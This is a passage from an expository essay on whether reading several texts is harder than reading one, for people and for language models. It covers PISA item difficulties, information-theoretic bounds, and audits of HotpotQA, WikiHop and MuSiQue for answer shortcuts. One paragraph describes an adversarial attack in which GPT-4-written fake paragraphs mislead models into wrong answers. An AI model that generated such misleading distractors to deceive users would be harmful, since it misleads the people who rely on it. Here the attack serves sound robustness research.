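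Shared difficulty is harder to remove. Suppose half the items have clear texts, on which the program always completes both steps, and half have obscure texts, on which it completes each step 80% of the time, independently of the other. It then averages 90% on each step but completes both on 82% of the items, not the 81% that multiplying the two averages gives. With the same averages, that figure could range from 80%, if its failures on the two steps never fell on the same item, to 90%, if they always did.

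Those two figures are the limits for any pair of steps with 90% accuracy. The program's score of 78% on questions like Q2 is below the lower limit, so dependence alone cannot explain it. At least 2 points must come from something else, such as steps that become harder in combination. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows that in longer chains, when success at earlier steps makes success at later ones more likely, the product of the step accuracies underestimates the accuracy of the whole chain. This kind of dependence can therefore hide an excess gap but cannot create a large one.

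Guessing also hides a gap. The product rule assumes that a failed step leads to a wrong answer, but a reader who doesn't find out who runs the library can still correctly guess Porto.

The number of attempts also matters, because some researchers count a question as solved if any of several attempts is right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, a 2026 paper, gives an example in which a model has two attempts at each of two subproblems and a 50% chance of solving either one on each attempt. Tested separately, it solves each subproblem at least once with probability 0.75, and the product is 0.5625. In the combined problem, a single attempt has to get both parts right, and the probability that at least one of two attempts does so is 0.4375. The excess gap is 12.5 points even though the steps are independent and no harder in combination. In this example, the product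 rule holds only for a single attempt.

Marking errors can also inflate the gap. In the mathematics tests of *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), models solved every step but failed the whole problem in 33% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. A language model that reviewed these failures attributed 22% to 29% of them to marking errors, such as the automatic checker failing to read a correct answer. Excluding those lowered the range to 24% to 37%. Reading benchmarks run a similar risk when multi-source items have longer answers.

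### A proposed ceiling on accuracy

The product rule treats each step separately. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, propose a limit on the whole task when a model answers in one go. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Their formula has four quantities:

- **β, the demand:** the uncertainty about the right answer, given the question and the texts.
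- **C, the capacity:** the entropy of the model's output, which caps how much information it can carry about the answer.
- **N:** the number of possible answers.
- **Acc:** the model's accuracy.

The output can remove at most C bits of uncertainty, so at least β − C bits remain. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the largest uncertainty that is compatible with a given accuracy. Combining the two gives the bound:

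h(Acc) + (1 − Acc) × log₂(N − 1) ≥ β − C

Here h(Acc) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, which is at most one bit. If the possible answers are about equally likely, the bound simplifies to Acc ≤ (C + 1)/β, with a maximum of 1. With a capacity of 200 bits, accuracy can reach 100% until the demand passes 201 bits, and at 402 bits it cannot exceed 50%. Wan and colleagues call this drop the "accuracy cliff".

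The derivation assumes that the model uses only the texts provided and produces a single output. Connecting the bound to actual questions takes a further assumption, because the team did not measure β. They supposed that it grows in proportion to the length of the texts, L, and that each extra hop multiplies this part by a constant:

β = β₀ + α × L × γ^(hops − 1)

They then tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on invented facts in contexts of 500 to 10,000 tokens, with one to four hops. For each prompt style, they fitted β₀, α, γ and C to 24 average F1 scores. When Qwen3-14B reasoned step by step, the fitted curve differed from the scores by only 0.03 on average.

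The curve fits well, but it is not an upper limit on the model's score. At two hops and 10,000 tokens, the fitted values for step-by-step reasoning give a maximum of about 0.64, but the model's F1 was 0.76. The fitted values are also hard to interpret as amounts of information. If a question has one right answer and the texts determine it, a perfect reader has no uncertainty left, so β is zero and the bound allows any accuracy. Even if a text left 10,000 answers equally likely, the demand would be only about 13 bits, far below the fitted capacity of 131 bits, near which the curve drops sharply. The fitted β is better understood as a general index of difficulty.

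The program that generated the questions also used 2.8 times as many look-alike distractor statements for four hops as for one, so γ mixes the effect of extra hops with the effect of extra distractors. The number of sources did not vary, since each question came with one artificial context.

The scores are still informative. With step-by-step reasoning at 500 tokens, Qwen3-14B had an F1 of 1.00 on one-hop questions and 0.98 on four-hop questions. These scores fell to 0.96 and 0.09 at 10,000 tokens. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the product rule predicts about 0.85 for four hops at the longer length, about 76 points above the actual score. This estimate is rough because the one-hop questions tested only the first link of each chain, and the later links may have been harder.

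Wan and colleagues also split each question into one-hop questions and asked the model each one in a separate call. At four hops and 8,000 tokens, F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.69. The bound applies to a single output, so it does not limit systems that search and reason over many calls, such as AI agents.

### Three conditions for evidence about comprehension

If the items really are multi-source, a gap between single-source and multi-source scores is almost enough to show that multi-source items are usually harder in the tests people use. Showing that a second source adds difficulty by itself requires better evidence.

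In test design, a score has *construct validity* if it supports the interpretation people put on it. Sugawara and colleagues apply this idea to reading benchmarks and give most weight to evidence that the questions test the intended steps of comprehension. A program's right answer is weak evidence of comprehension if the program could have reached it without those steps. Applying their argument to a source gap leads to three conditions.

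A multi-source item should need every text. Sugawara and colleagues suggest removing the feature that a question is supposed to test and checking whether people can still answer. For a multi-source item, this means leaving out each text in turn (a leave-one-out test). In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a document says that Thomas Nabbes wrote the play *Hannibal and Scipio*, and later that Thomas was educated at Exeter College. Asked where the play's author was educated, a program can look for "educated at" and answer correctly without finding out who the author was. Items like this make a source gap look smaller than it is. Prior knowledge has the same effect, so Sugawara and colleagues recommend considering fictional or counterfactual texts.

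**Other sources of difficulty are matched.** The two groups of items should match in number of hops, context length, distractors and distance between pieces of evidence, and have answers of a similar form. Xiao and colleagues' comparison does not do this, though they did not design it to measure a source gap. Their questions that need one sentence come from SQuAD and two other datasets, and those that need several come from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and RACE, so the texts differ as well as the reasoning. A matched pair for Q2 would use the version of the notice that ends "Ms Vale grew up in Porto", so that only the second source is removed. Controlled experiments like this make the product rule unnecessary, because both versions have the same number of steps.

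Without a matched pair, a researcher needs to measure the accuracy of each component step separately to calculate the excess gap. The program should answer the component questions with the same texts, scoring and number of attempts as the full question. Sugawara and colleagues propose something similar, with sets of questions in which a correct answer to one depends on correct answers to others.

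Separate measurement also shows what kind of failure a gap reflects. A program that reads both opening times correctly but gets Q3 wrong has failed at subtraction, which is hardly a failure of reading. The component questions for Q4 would cover what time each text gives and when each text appeared. If the program answers all of these correctly and still cannot explain the disagreement, it has failed at reconciling the texts, the step the documents model was designed for.

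## How human readers score on single-source and multi-source items

PISA has the largest set of human scores on both kinds of item. The OECD's *What can students do in reading?*, a chapter of the 2018 results, gives mean scores on a single-source and a multiple-source scale for the 69 countries and economies with computer-based results. The OECD assigned each question to a scale by how many sources a student needs to answer it correctly, regardless of how many appeared on the screen.

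On average across OECD countries, students scored 490 on the multiple-source scale and 485 on the single-source scale. The multiple-source mean was higher in 60 of the 69 places, equal in four and lower in five. Switzerland and the Slovak Republic had the largest difference, with multiple-source means 12 points higher than their single-source means.

The OECD says that raw differences between the two scales "have no practical meaning", although these figures look like a negative source gap. Lafontaine (2020), a member of PISA's reading expert group, read them that way in *PISA 2018 assessment of reading literacy*, saying that students did "somewhat better" on multiple sources.

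The five-point difference is small. According to the OECD's *How PISA results are reported*, the standard deviation of PISA scores is about 100 points, so the effect size is 0.05. A proficiency level, the band PISA uses to describe what students can do, covers about 80 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, since the sampling error of an OECD average is only about 0.4 points. However, the two numbers are on different scales.

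### Item response theory

PISA cannot score students by the percentage of questions they get right, because they answer different questions. In 2018, each student began with a block of 7 to 10 questions. The OECD explains that the computer then gave students who did well a 90% chance of a harder block, and students who did badly a 90% chance of an easier one. A strong reader and a weak reader could therefore get the same percentage right.

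*Item response theory* deals with this by estimating the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student together. The simplest version of the model has one equation:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A reader with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance for one of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. PISA's model also accounts for some questions separating strong from weak readers more sharply than others. The OECD then puts students and questions on one scale, where students are likely to correctly answer questions at or below their own score.

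The model's predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If every ability and every difficulty went up by 2, the predictions would stay the same, so the data cannot determine the zero point. Someone has to choose it, for instance by setting the average student to a certain score. Each scale needs its own choice, so a five-point difference between the means of two scales may reflect only those choices.

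The model also removes the difference in difficulty that a source gap is supposed to measure. If PISA replaced all its multi-source questions with much harder ones, fewer students would answer them correctly. But the model would raise the questions' estimated difficulty to match, so students' estimated ability and the mean on the multiple-source scale would stay about the same.

The two scales can show how countries compare with one another once the OECD has standardised the scores, using the mean and spread across all participating countries. Slovenia's students scored two points lower on single sources than on multiple sources, yet they count as relatively stronger on single sources because most other countries had a larger difference. Australia's students scored five points higher on multiple sources, but this difference was too typical to count as a relative strength.

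Countries that are relatively stronger on multi-source items tend to have higher reading scores overall. The OECD suggests that this is because reading a single text is a basic skill that students develop first. The relationship is weak, with one measure accounting for 12% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.12). Even if students do learn to read multiple sources later, multi-source questions need not be harder.

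On this kind of scale, the source gap also depends on the reader's ability, even when the difference in difficulty is fixed. If a single-source question has a difficulty of 0 and a multi-source question has a difficulty of 1, a reader with an ability of 0.5 answers the first correctly 62% of the time and the second 38% of the time, a gap of 24 points. For a reader with an ability of 3, the figures are 95% and 88%, a gap of 7 points.

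### Difficulty of the released questions

Testing whether multi-source items are harder for people requires comparing the difficulty of individual questions on a common scale. The OECD warns that several sources do not necessarily make a task harder, and this warning reflects how it built the test. The designers included easy searches so that the number of texts would not correlate with the amount of reading. They also had to leave out open-ended web searches because students had limited time and worked offline. Both decisions probably made the multi-source questions easier than they might have been.

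However, the OECD says in the same chapter that questions requiring an inference across texts tend to need a high level of proficiency, perhaps because they involve "distinct and demanding cognitive processes". Finding the right text in a set and combining two texts could therefore differ a good deal in difficulty, although both count towards the multiple-source scale.

The OECD has published difficulties for 21 of the 28 reading questions it released from the 2018 cycle. The other seven belong to a unit on the Galapagos Islands that no student took. Of the 21, only the seven Rapa Nui questions were in the main survey, and the rest come from the field trial.

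The table sorts 18 of the questions by the number of sources needed, based on the reading process that the OECD and ETS give for each question and, for Rapa Nui, the order in which the texts appear. Each question counts once, however many rows it has. Each entry gives the question's number, then its difficulty in PISA points.

| Unit | One source needed | Several sources needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken Forum (field trial) | 1: 328; 2: 357; 3: 458; 4: 328; 5: 347; 6: 409 | 7: 466 |
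| Cow's Milk (field trial) | 1: 323; 2: 452; 3: 539 | 7: 506 |
| Rapa Nui (main survey) | 1: 559; 2: 513; 3: 654; 4: 634 | 5: 597; 6: 665; 7: 588 |
| Number of questions | 13 | 5 |
| Mean difficulty | 454 | 564 |

The multi-source questions are 110 points harder on average, more than a whole proficiency level. The table leaves out questions 4, 5 and 6 of Cow's Milk (difficulties 498, 662 and 406) because the OECD's chapter does not give the number of sources they need. Depending on which group each of those three belongs to, the difference could be anywhere from 64 to 127 points.

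Much of the 110-point difference comes from the choice of units. Six of the 13 single-source questions are about Chicken Forum, a short thread that ETS designed to give weaker readers a chance. Three of the five multi-source questions are about Rapa Nui, which the OECD intended to be moderately to very difficult. Within a unit, where the topic and texts are much the same, the difference is smaller, at 95 points in Chicken Forum, 68 in Cow's Milk and 27 in Rapa Nui. The Chicken Forum and Cow's Milk figures each rest on a single multi-source question.

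Even comparisons within a unit are unfair, because PISA often orders a unit's questions from easy to hard. A multi-source question at the end may be hard partly because the designers wanted a hard question there.

Some single-source questions are very hard because the text is long or contains distracting material. The first Rapa Nui question, about when the professor started her field work, has a difficulty of 559 points, 93 more than the multi-source question in Chicken Forum. The OECD attributes its difficulty to the length of the blog and to tempting wrong answers, such as "One year ago" and "During the 1990s", that match phrases in the text.

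The Chicken Forum question requires students to combine posts by two users. Frank tells Ivana_88 that she can give her hen aspirin, and students have to explain why he doesn't say exactly how much. He gives a dose per kilogram, but Ivana_88 never mentioned the hen's weight. The OECD notes that this was one of the easier multi-source questions because each post is short.

In Rapa Nui, the hardest single-source question is the fact-or-opinion one. It is harder (654) than either question about the conflict between the theories (597 and 588), probably in part because full credit requires five correct rows. The last question, which asks what caused the large trees to disappear, has no single correct answer. A student can get full credit for saying that it is too hard to know from these texts and that more information is needed, but a bare "We don't know" gets no credit.

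Ten questions in the 2018 computer-based test were at Level 6, the top of the scale, but the OECD released none of them. Its example of a Level 6 question comes from the 2009 test and uses one text, a scene from a play. Students have to say what the characters were doing just before the curtain went up. To answer, they must switch from the theatre, where there is a curtain, to the fictional world, where the characters were having dinner. The relevant lines are about halfway through the scene.

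Some Chicken Forum questions in the table could go in either column. Question 3, on the relevance of five posts, requires reading all of them, but ETS lists it under a process that the OECD's plan treats as single-source. Moving it to the other column reduces the overall difference from 110 points to 93. ETS warns that the field-trial difficulties are less certain because fewer students took part. It first estimated questions 1 and 4 of Chicken Forum at Level 1a, but the OECD later placed both at 328 points, in Level 1b.

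Five multi-source questions are a small sample from a test of 245. In PISA 2018, differences between questions accounted for 27% to 35% of the variation in whether an answer was right, depending on the subject and averaged across countries. Differences between students within a school accounted for 10% to 12%, and differences between schools for 5% to 7%. Five different multi-source questions could therefore easily have given a much larger difference or none. The released questions are consistent with the weaker claim, that multi-source items are usually harder in practice, but are far too few to establish it. They cannot be used to test the stronger claim because they are not matched.

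According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), the designers built the 2022 reading test from the 2018 questions that remained after some were released, changing the groups of questions as little as possible. An analysis of the 2022 answers would therefore cover largely the same items with different students.

### Is reading several texts a separate skill?

Adding a second source could change how human readers rank against one another, which average difficulty doesn't measure. Some people might understand a single text well but be poor at combining several. Single-source and multi-source items would then rank readers differently, whichever kind was harder. The two kinds could also rank readers in exactly the same order even if one were far more difficult.

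Countries rank almost identically on the two scales, and the OECD's mean scores for the 69 countries and economies have a correlation of 0.998 between them. This is weaker evidence than it looks that students do equally well on both scales, because a national mean averages over thousands of students and hides those who do well on one scale and badly on the other. Countries also differ so widely in reading, from a single-source mean of 332 in the Philippines to 556 in the four Chinese provinces and municipalities that took part, that national means on almost any two reading scales would be highly correlated.

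For individual students, the OECD says only that scores on any section of the reading test are highly correlated with scores on the others. The earlier PISA test of 2009 gives an idea of how high such correlations can be. Lange and Rindermann, in *Reading Sub-Competence Correlations* (2026), analysed its results for 74 countries and federal states. That test had separate reading scales for finding information, interpreting it and reflecting on it. The correlations among these scales, mathematics and science averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. These are *latent* correlations, meaning they are corrected for the measurement error in each score. Uncorrected correlations were 0.12 to 0.24 lower in German data from the 2000 test.

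Lange and Rindermann then fitted a model in which each reading score depends on a general ability, shared with mathematics and science, and on an ability specific to reading. The reading scales had an average loading of 0.82 on the general ability and 0.47 on the reading-specific ability. The square of a loading gives the share of variation explained, so the general ability accounts for roughly two-thirds of the differences in students' reading scores and the reading-specific ability for about a fifth. Lange and Rindermann conclude that PISA mainly measures general cognitive ability.

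These correlations are high partly because questions assigned to different scales often require the same work. In the question about the play, for example, a student has to find the right lines before interpreting them. Multi-source questions also require some of the same work as single-source questions, because combining texts depends on understanding each one. However, the 2009 scales did not separate single from multiple sources, and the OECD's source scales may correlate differently.

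Psychologists have also tested the link between the two kinds of reading more directly. In one experiment, 114 students read several texts on each of two topics. For each topic they wrote an essay and completed a sentence verification task, in which readers judge statements against what they have read. The researchers scored both tasks at three levels: picking out the main ideas, forming generalisations and drawing deeper inferences. They then used regression models to see which student characteristics predicted the scores.

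Comprehension of single texts predicted how well students integrated several texts, but the strength of the link depended on the comprehension measure, the task and the level. Reading strategies, interest and vocabulary also predicted integration. Reporting a single correlation between the two skills would therefore be misleading, because an essay and a set of true-or-false statements draw on them differently.

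The experiment could not measure a source gap because it had no matched questions answerable from a single text. It also compared students without changing the texts, so a student who understands single texts well and integrates them well may do both because they know more words or care more about the topic.

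## Checks on whether the questions need more than one text

Q2 asks where the person who runs the Elm Street library grew up. The newspaper report names only one city, so a reader who has never seen the notice can correctly answer "Porto". If the report added that a Tom Reyes grew up in Lyon, that reader would have to choose between two cities, even though the wording of Q2 would be the same. Whether an item needs two texts therefore depends on the texts as well as the question. Researchers who build large benchmarks took some years to find out how often their items can be answered from one text.

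### Building WikiHop and HotpotQA

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, generated the questions of WikiHop automatically from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai is India, and removing "India" turns this fact into a query. They kept a query only if the subject's own Wikipedia article did not state the answer. A program then followed links from that article to others, in chains of up to three, and collected their opening paragraphs. Some chains led to India and others to wrong answers of the same type, such as Pakistan and Iran. The model receives the query, the paragraphs and a list of candidate answers. It has to learn from one paragraph that the gardens are in Mumbai and from another that Mumbai is in India.

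Welbl and colleagues found that certain documents in their dataset kept appearing with the same answer. If an item included the article on London, for example, the answer was probably the United Kingdom, whatever the query. A model designed to exploit such patterns could score 74.6%. The researchers therefore discarded every item with a document and an answer that had occurred together more than 20 times, which cut the training items from about 528,000 to 44,000. On a human-checked test set, the best model then scored 54.5% and people scored 85.0%.

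WikiHop also had questions that could not be answered even from the full set of texts. Human annotators could infer the answer from the documents in only 74.1% of the samples they checked. According to *Explore, Propose, and Assemble* (2019), items in the development set are labeled for whether the answer follows from the texts and whether the reasoning requires one document or several.

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to write the questions in *HotpotQA*, because a database limits questions to the relations it stores. For most questions, a worker saw the opening paragraphs of two linked Wikipedia articles and had to write a question that required both. The paragraphs share a *bridge entity*, the person or thing that connects them. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader first has to identify Thom Yorke. The rest are comparison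 questions about two similar things, such as two basketball players. The team noticed that these can sometimes be answered from one article. Anyone who reads that Iron Maiden is British can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both articles.

HotpotQA has 112,779 questions. Yang and colleagues sampled the work of the most productive writers and set aside 18,089 questions by those who mostly wrote questions that one paragraph could answer. They reserved for testing only those remaining questions that their own models could not answer with confidence. In the *distractor setting*, each question comes with the two paragraphs its writer saw and eight others that a search found because they shared words with the question. In a manual check, the team judged 92.0% of the development questions to be multi-hop.

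Wikipedia articles have separate pages and editing histories, but their editors follow common rules and link the pages to one another, so the articles are only weakly independent sources. The audits that followed tested whether the items needed two paragraphs at all, which is a more basic question.

### Models limited to one sentence or one paragraph

A model that cannot combine texts should do badly on items that require it. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a model to find the sentence containing the answer while scoring each sentence separately. It found the right sentence for 66.1% of WikiHop items and 57.2% of HotpotQA items, compared with 6.5% and 5.4% for a sentence chosen at random. One HotpotQA question is where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The reader is meant to identify the company as the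 Oberoi Group, then find that its head office is in Delhi. But one sentence contains the phrase "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", so a model can find the answer by matching words.

These percentages somewhat overstate the model's ability to answer the questions, since finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, and some HotpotQA sentences contain several plausible answers.

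Chen and Durrett also tested a model without the documents. Given only the query and the list of candidates, it scored 59.7% on WikiHop, while three published systems that read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. The candidates themselves contained strong clues to the answers. In one item about a man's employer, only one candidate, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, was an organisation that could have employed him. When HotpotQA was turned into a multiple-choice test, the model without documents scored 68.0%, and two models with documents scored 70.0% and 68.8%. Chen and Durrett drew the wrong options at random, which probably made this version easier than a carefully written one.

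Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, limited the language model BERT to one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, BERT produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The researchers kept the answer from the paragraph with the lowest such score. This gave an F1 of 67.1 on HotpotQA, close to the 69.8 of the best system they listed.

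Graduate students then answered 200 bridge questions, some with all ten paragraphs and others with one of the two supporting paragraphs removed. F1 was 87.4 with all ten and 82.1 with one removed. The paragraph containing the answer was never removed, so this was half of a leave-one-out test, but that half detects guesses like "Porto".

To find out why one paragraph was so often enough, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

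| Finding | Questions |
|---|---|
| The reader needs both paragraphs | 27 |
| The distractors contain no rival answer of the right type | 35 |
| Part of the question is enough to identify the answer | 26 |
| The question is an ordinary single-hop one | 8 |
| The answer key is wrong or ambiguous | 4 |

One of the 35 questions with weak distractors asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held a government position, so the reader can ignore the film, as in Q2. One of the 26 asks about an industrialist who founded Kaiser Ventures and became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had one founder, so the reader doesn't need the clue about shipbuilding, however many distractors there are.

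These results seem to contradict the 92.0% that Yang and colleagues reported. That figure also covers comparison questions, but the main difference is probably that Yang and colleagues classified the reasoning a question describes, while Min and colleagues took into account the paragraphs supplied with it.

Comparison questions were more robust. Min and colleagues used automatic rules to class 45% as needing both paragraphs, 17% as needing one and 36% as depending on the context. The one-paragraph model was close to chance on the questions that needed both paragraphs and on the context-dependent ones. Q3, which compares two opening times, is more like the comparison questions than the bridge questions.

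Mislabelling on this scale can hide most of a source gap. If a test labels all valid bridge questions as multi-source but only 27 of every 96 need both paragraphs, a true gap of 12 points is measured as 3.4 points.

Better distractors helped only partly. Min and colleagues replaced the eight distractors with paragraphs chosen to mislead their one-paragraph model. Its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after they retrained it on distractors of this type. Distractors that remove a shortcut for one model may therefore leave other shortcuts that another model can use.

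### Disconnected reasoning

The 2019 audits showed that a restricted model could score well, but not whether ordinary models, which see all the paragraphs, also skip combining them. Trivedi et al. (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, developed a way to estimate this for any model. They call a model's reasoning *disconnected* when it uses each supporting text without letting the information in one affect how it selects or uses the other.

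In one example, the reader has to find the country that became independent in the year the Cold War started. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to 1947. A model can find the only paragraph about a country gaining independence at a stated time and answer "India" without checking the year against the other paragraph.

For an item with two supporting texts, the test works as follows:

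1. Remove one supporting text, ask the question, and record the answer and the model's confidence in it.
2. Put that text back, remove the other, and ask again.
3. Keep the more confident answer. If it is correct, the model could have answered without connecting the two texts.

When an item has more than two supporting texts, the researchers divide them into two groups in every possible way and remove one group at a time. There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to divide n texts, so three texts give three divisions and four give seven. An item counts as open to disconnected reasoning if a model answers it correctly under at least one division.

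The language model XLNet scored an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but Trivedi and colleagues attributed only 17.5 of those points to combining facts. A much simpler earlier model had gained about as many points that way, so most of the apparent progress between the two models came from better use of shortcuts.

The test can be unfair to a model that already knows one of the facts. If XLNet had learned in training that the Cold War began in 1947, it could connect that date to India's independence without the other paragraph, and the test would count this as disconnected reasoning.

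The researchers also proposed a stricter scoring rule. They gave the model copies of each item with supporting texts missing, and it had to recognise that these copies were insufficient. One mistake about sufficiency meant no credit for the whole item. Under this rule, XLNet's score from disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7, even though the researchers had trained it specifically to use such reasoning. A reader who answers "Porto" from the newspaper report alone would fail the equivalent test on Q2, because the correct response is that the report doesn't identify who runs the library.

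### MuSiQue and questions built from single steps

Largely the same group then tried to prevent the problem when building *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021). They collected single-hop questions from five existing Wikipedia-based datasets and joined pairs in which the answer to one question appears in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The two questions had to have different supporting paragraphs. The group also built longer chains and branching combinations, with up to four hops.

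The links between steps matter because a model may do better by skipping to the last one. By the product rule, a model that completes each step with probability p gets through all k steps with probability at most pᵏ. Suppose it can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r, however long the chain is. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.7, working through the steps is better for two hops (0.81) but worse for four (0.66). A designer therefore wants r to be well below pᵏ.

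The team wrote this aim as two conditions. M stands for a strong trained model, C for the paragraphs supplied, qᵢ for a step, aᵢ for its answer, and aⱼ for the earlier answer that the step depends on:

M(qᵢ with aⱼ masked, C) ≠ aᵢ for every link between steps

M(qᵢ, no text) ≠ aᵢ for every step

Under the masking check, the model must fail on "Who succeeded [blank]?" even with the paragraphs. Under the no-text check, it must fail on each step without any text, so that it cannot answer from memory. In practice, the team applied the no-text check only to the first question of each pair, because the masking check already removed some of the others.

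The no-text check kept 74.5% of the opening questions, but masking kept only 26.5% of the follow-up questions. When the researchers repeated the checks on the finished validation set with models trained on the final data, 87.7% of the opening questions and 79.0% of the follow-up questions passed. About a fifth of the follow-up questions could still be answered without the earlier answer, so how well even this filter works depends on the models used to run it.

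To limit other shortcuts, the team also removed overlap between training and test questions, so that a model could not reuse memorised answers, and gave each item 20 paragraphs instead of ten. The distractors were paragraphs that could serve as supporting texts for other questions, so they were hard to recognise by style. Workers then wrote each chain as one natural question. The dataset has 24,814 questions, of which 16,899 have two hops, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four.

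The table compares MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, an earlier dataset that joins facts by hand-written rules. The scores are F1, and the models had 20,000 training questions from each dataset.

| Test | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model reading one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Score available through disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

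The best full model scored 49.8 on MuSiQue, 28.2 points below people. The gap on 2WikiMultihopQA was 3.4 points. Trivedi and colleagues describe the overall change as a threefold increase in the human-machine gap.

They also rebuilt the dataset without some of the safeguards. Without the two filtering checks, the one-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. With an ordinary random split between training and test questions, it rose to 85.1, and a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question reached 69.5. Shortcuts from repeated answers can thus matter as much as shortcuts in the texts.

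The larger human-machine gap is good evidence that MuSiQue is harder to answer using shortcuts, but poor evidence that a second text makes reading harder, since MuSiQue also has more hops and twice as many paragraphs, and people found it harder too. Selecting questions that models had failed could also have widened the gap. To check this, the team tested an older type of model, unrelated to those used for filtering, and it scored even lower, at 13.6.

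Filtering for items that models cannot solve can also retain items whose texts don't contain enough information to answer them. In *MoreHopQA*, Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues (2024) found a MuSiQue question about the spouse of the author of *Queen of the Elephants*. One paragraph names the author as Mark Shand. The other describes the actress Clio Goldsmith, the expected answer, but doesn't mention Shand or a marriage. They wanted to reuse 226 MuSiQue questions but kept only 34, mainly because many of the others had several acceptable answers.

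### Plausible distractors for language models

Recent language models usually answer benchmark questions without special training on the benchmark, so they have less opportunity to learn its quirks. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) found that they take shortcuts anyway. Llama-2-13B had an F1 of 68.7 on a set of HotpotQA questions and still reached 44.2 on a set without the paragraph containing the link. The two sets were not identical, so the difference is approximate.

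An older attack, which added paragraphs worded like the question, had worked well on models trained on HotpotQA but had almost no effect on three newer models. Bhuiya and colleagues therefore created sets of fake paragraphs that together lead to a wrong answer. One question asks how many people fit into the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs hockey team played its home games. The researchers changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs to match. In the first, the team played its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in the second, that arena has 4,500 seats. The real arena, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, seats 3,677. The fake paragraphs replaced existing distractors, so there were still ten paragraphs.

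With four fake paragraphs, GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 78.5 to 43.1, a relative drop of 45%. GPT-4 lost 14 points. The researchers checked 232 of the new items by hand and discarded 13 whose fake paragraphs contradicted the real ones. In a small study, people had no trouble finding the right answers. The results show that models often missed a detail the correct answer depended on, but not that they had ignored one of the texts in the original items, since a reader can combine both texts and still be misled by a third.

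Schnitzler and colleagues looked for shortcuts by asking models about each step separately. In 28.7% of cases, GPT-4 answered a two-hop question correctly but got at least one of its component questions wrong, which they classed as shortcut reasoning. The test covered only 150 samples, and it scored answers by exact match, so some component answers marked wrong could have differed only in wording.

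Researchers still use the older datasets. *KGCaRe* (2026) evaluates its system on 500 HotpotQA questions and describes the whole development set as hard multi-hop questions. Min and colleagues drew their 100 bridge questions from that set. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* uses WikiHop, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the 2,417 development questions of MuSiQue. Anyone who interprets such scores as evidence about combining texts should first check how many of the questions need more than one text.

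### Leave-one-out and no-context checks

Checks matter more now that language models write many benchmark questions. *BRIEF* (2024) warns that such questions can look complex without requiring several sources. Its pipeline splits each new question into single-hop parts and discards the question if the documents offer no useful evidence for one of the parts.

The *XL-DocBench* team applied a *leave-one-out test* to the *branches* of its documents, the chapters or sections from which a language model drafts each question. If U is the set of chosen branches and C(·) is their content, the draft q has to satisfy this rule:

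for every branch u in U, q is not answerable from C(U without u)

For Q2, the rule requires checking that neither of the two branches, the notice and the report, is enough on its own to answer the question. A second language model judges this and rejects the draft if either text is enough. Q2 would probably fail the check on the report if the judge guesses.

The team says the rule doesn't show that the final evidence is the smallest possible set or identify the pages that a reader needs. In the finished benchmark, experts marked evidence on only one page for 416 of the 1,519 questions and on several pages for the other 1,103, although the drafting process was designed to draw on several branches. A draft that passes the rule can also become easier when the program later rewrites it with more concrete details.

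The *no-context filter* catches a different fault. The judge sees the question without any documents, and the team rejects the question if the judge can infer the answer from general knowledge, from information about the document such as its title, or from the wording. This filter rejected more questions than any other, though the team doesn't give a count for each one. The totals were as follows:

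| Stage | Questions left | Share of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts by a language model | 3,550 | 100% |
| Accepted by human experts | 2,104 | 59.3% |
| Left after the removal of easier questions | 1,519 | 42.8% |

The last cut makes it harder to measure the gap between single-document and cross-document scores. Removing easy questions lowers scores, and if a larger share of the single-document questions was easy, the cut would also shrink the gap. Only 165 of the remaining questions are cross-document, so the measured gap depends a good deal on which ones were kept.

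### Whether shortcut-free questions are artificial

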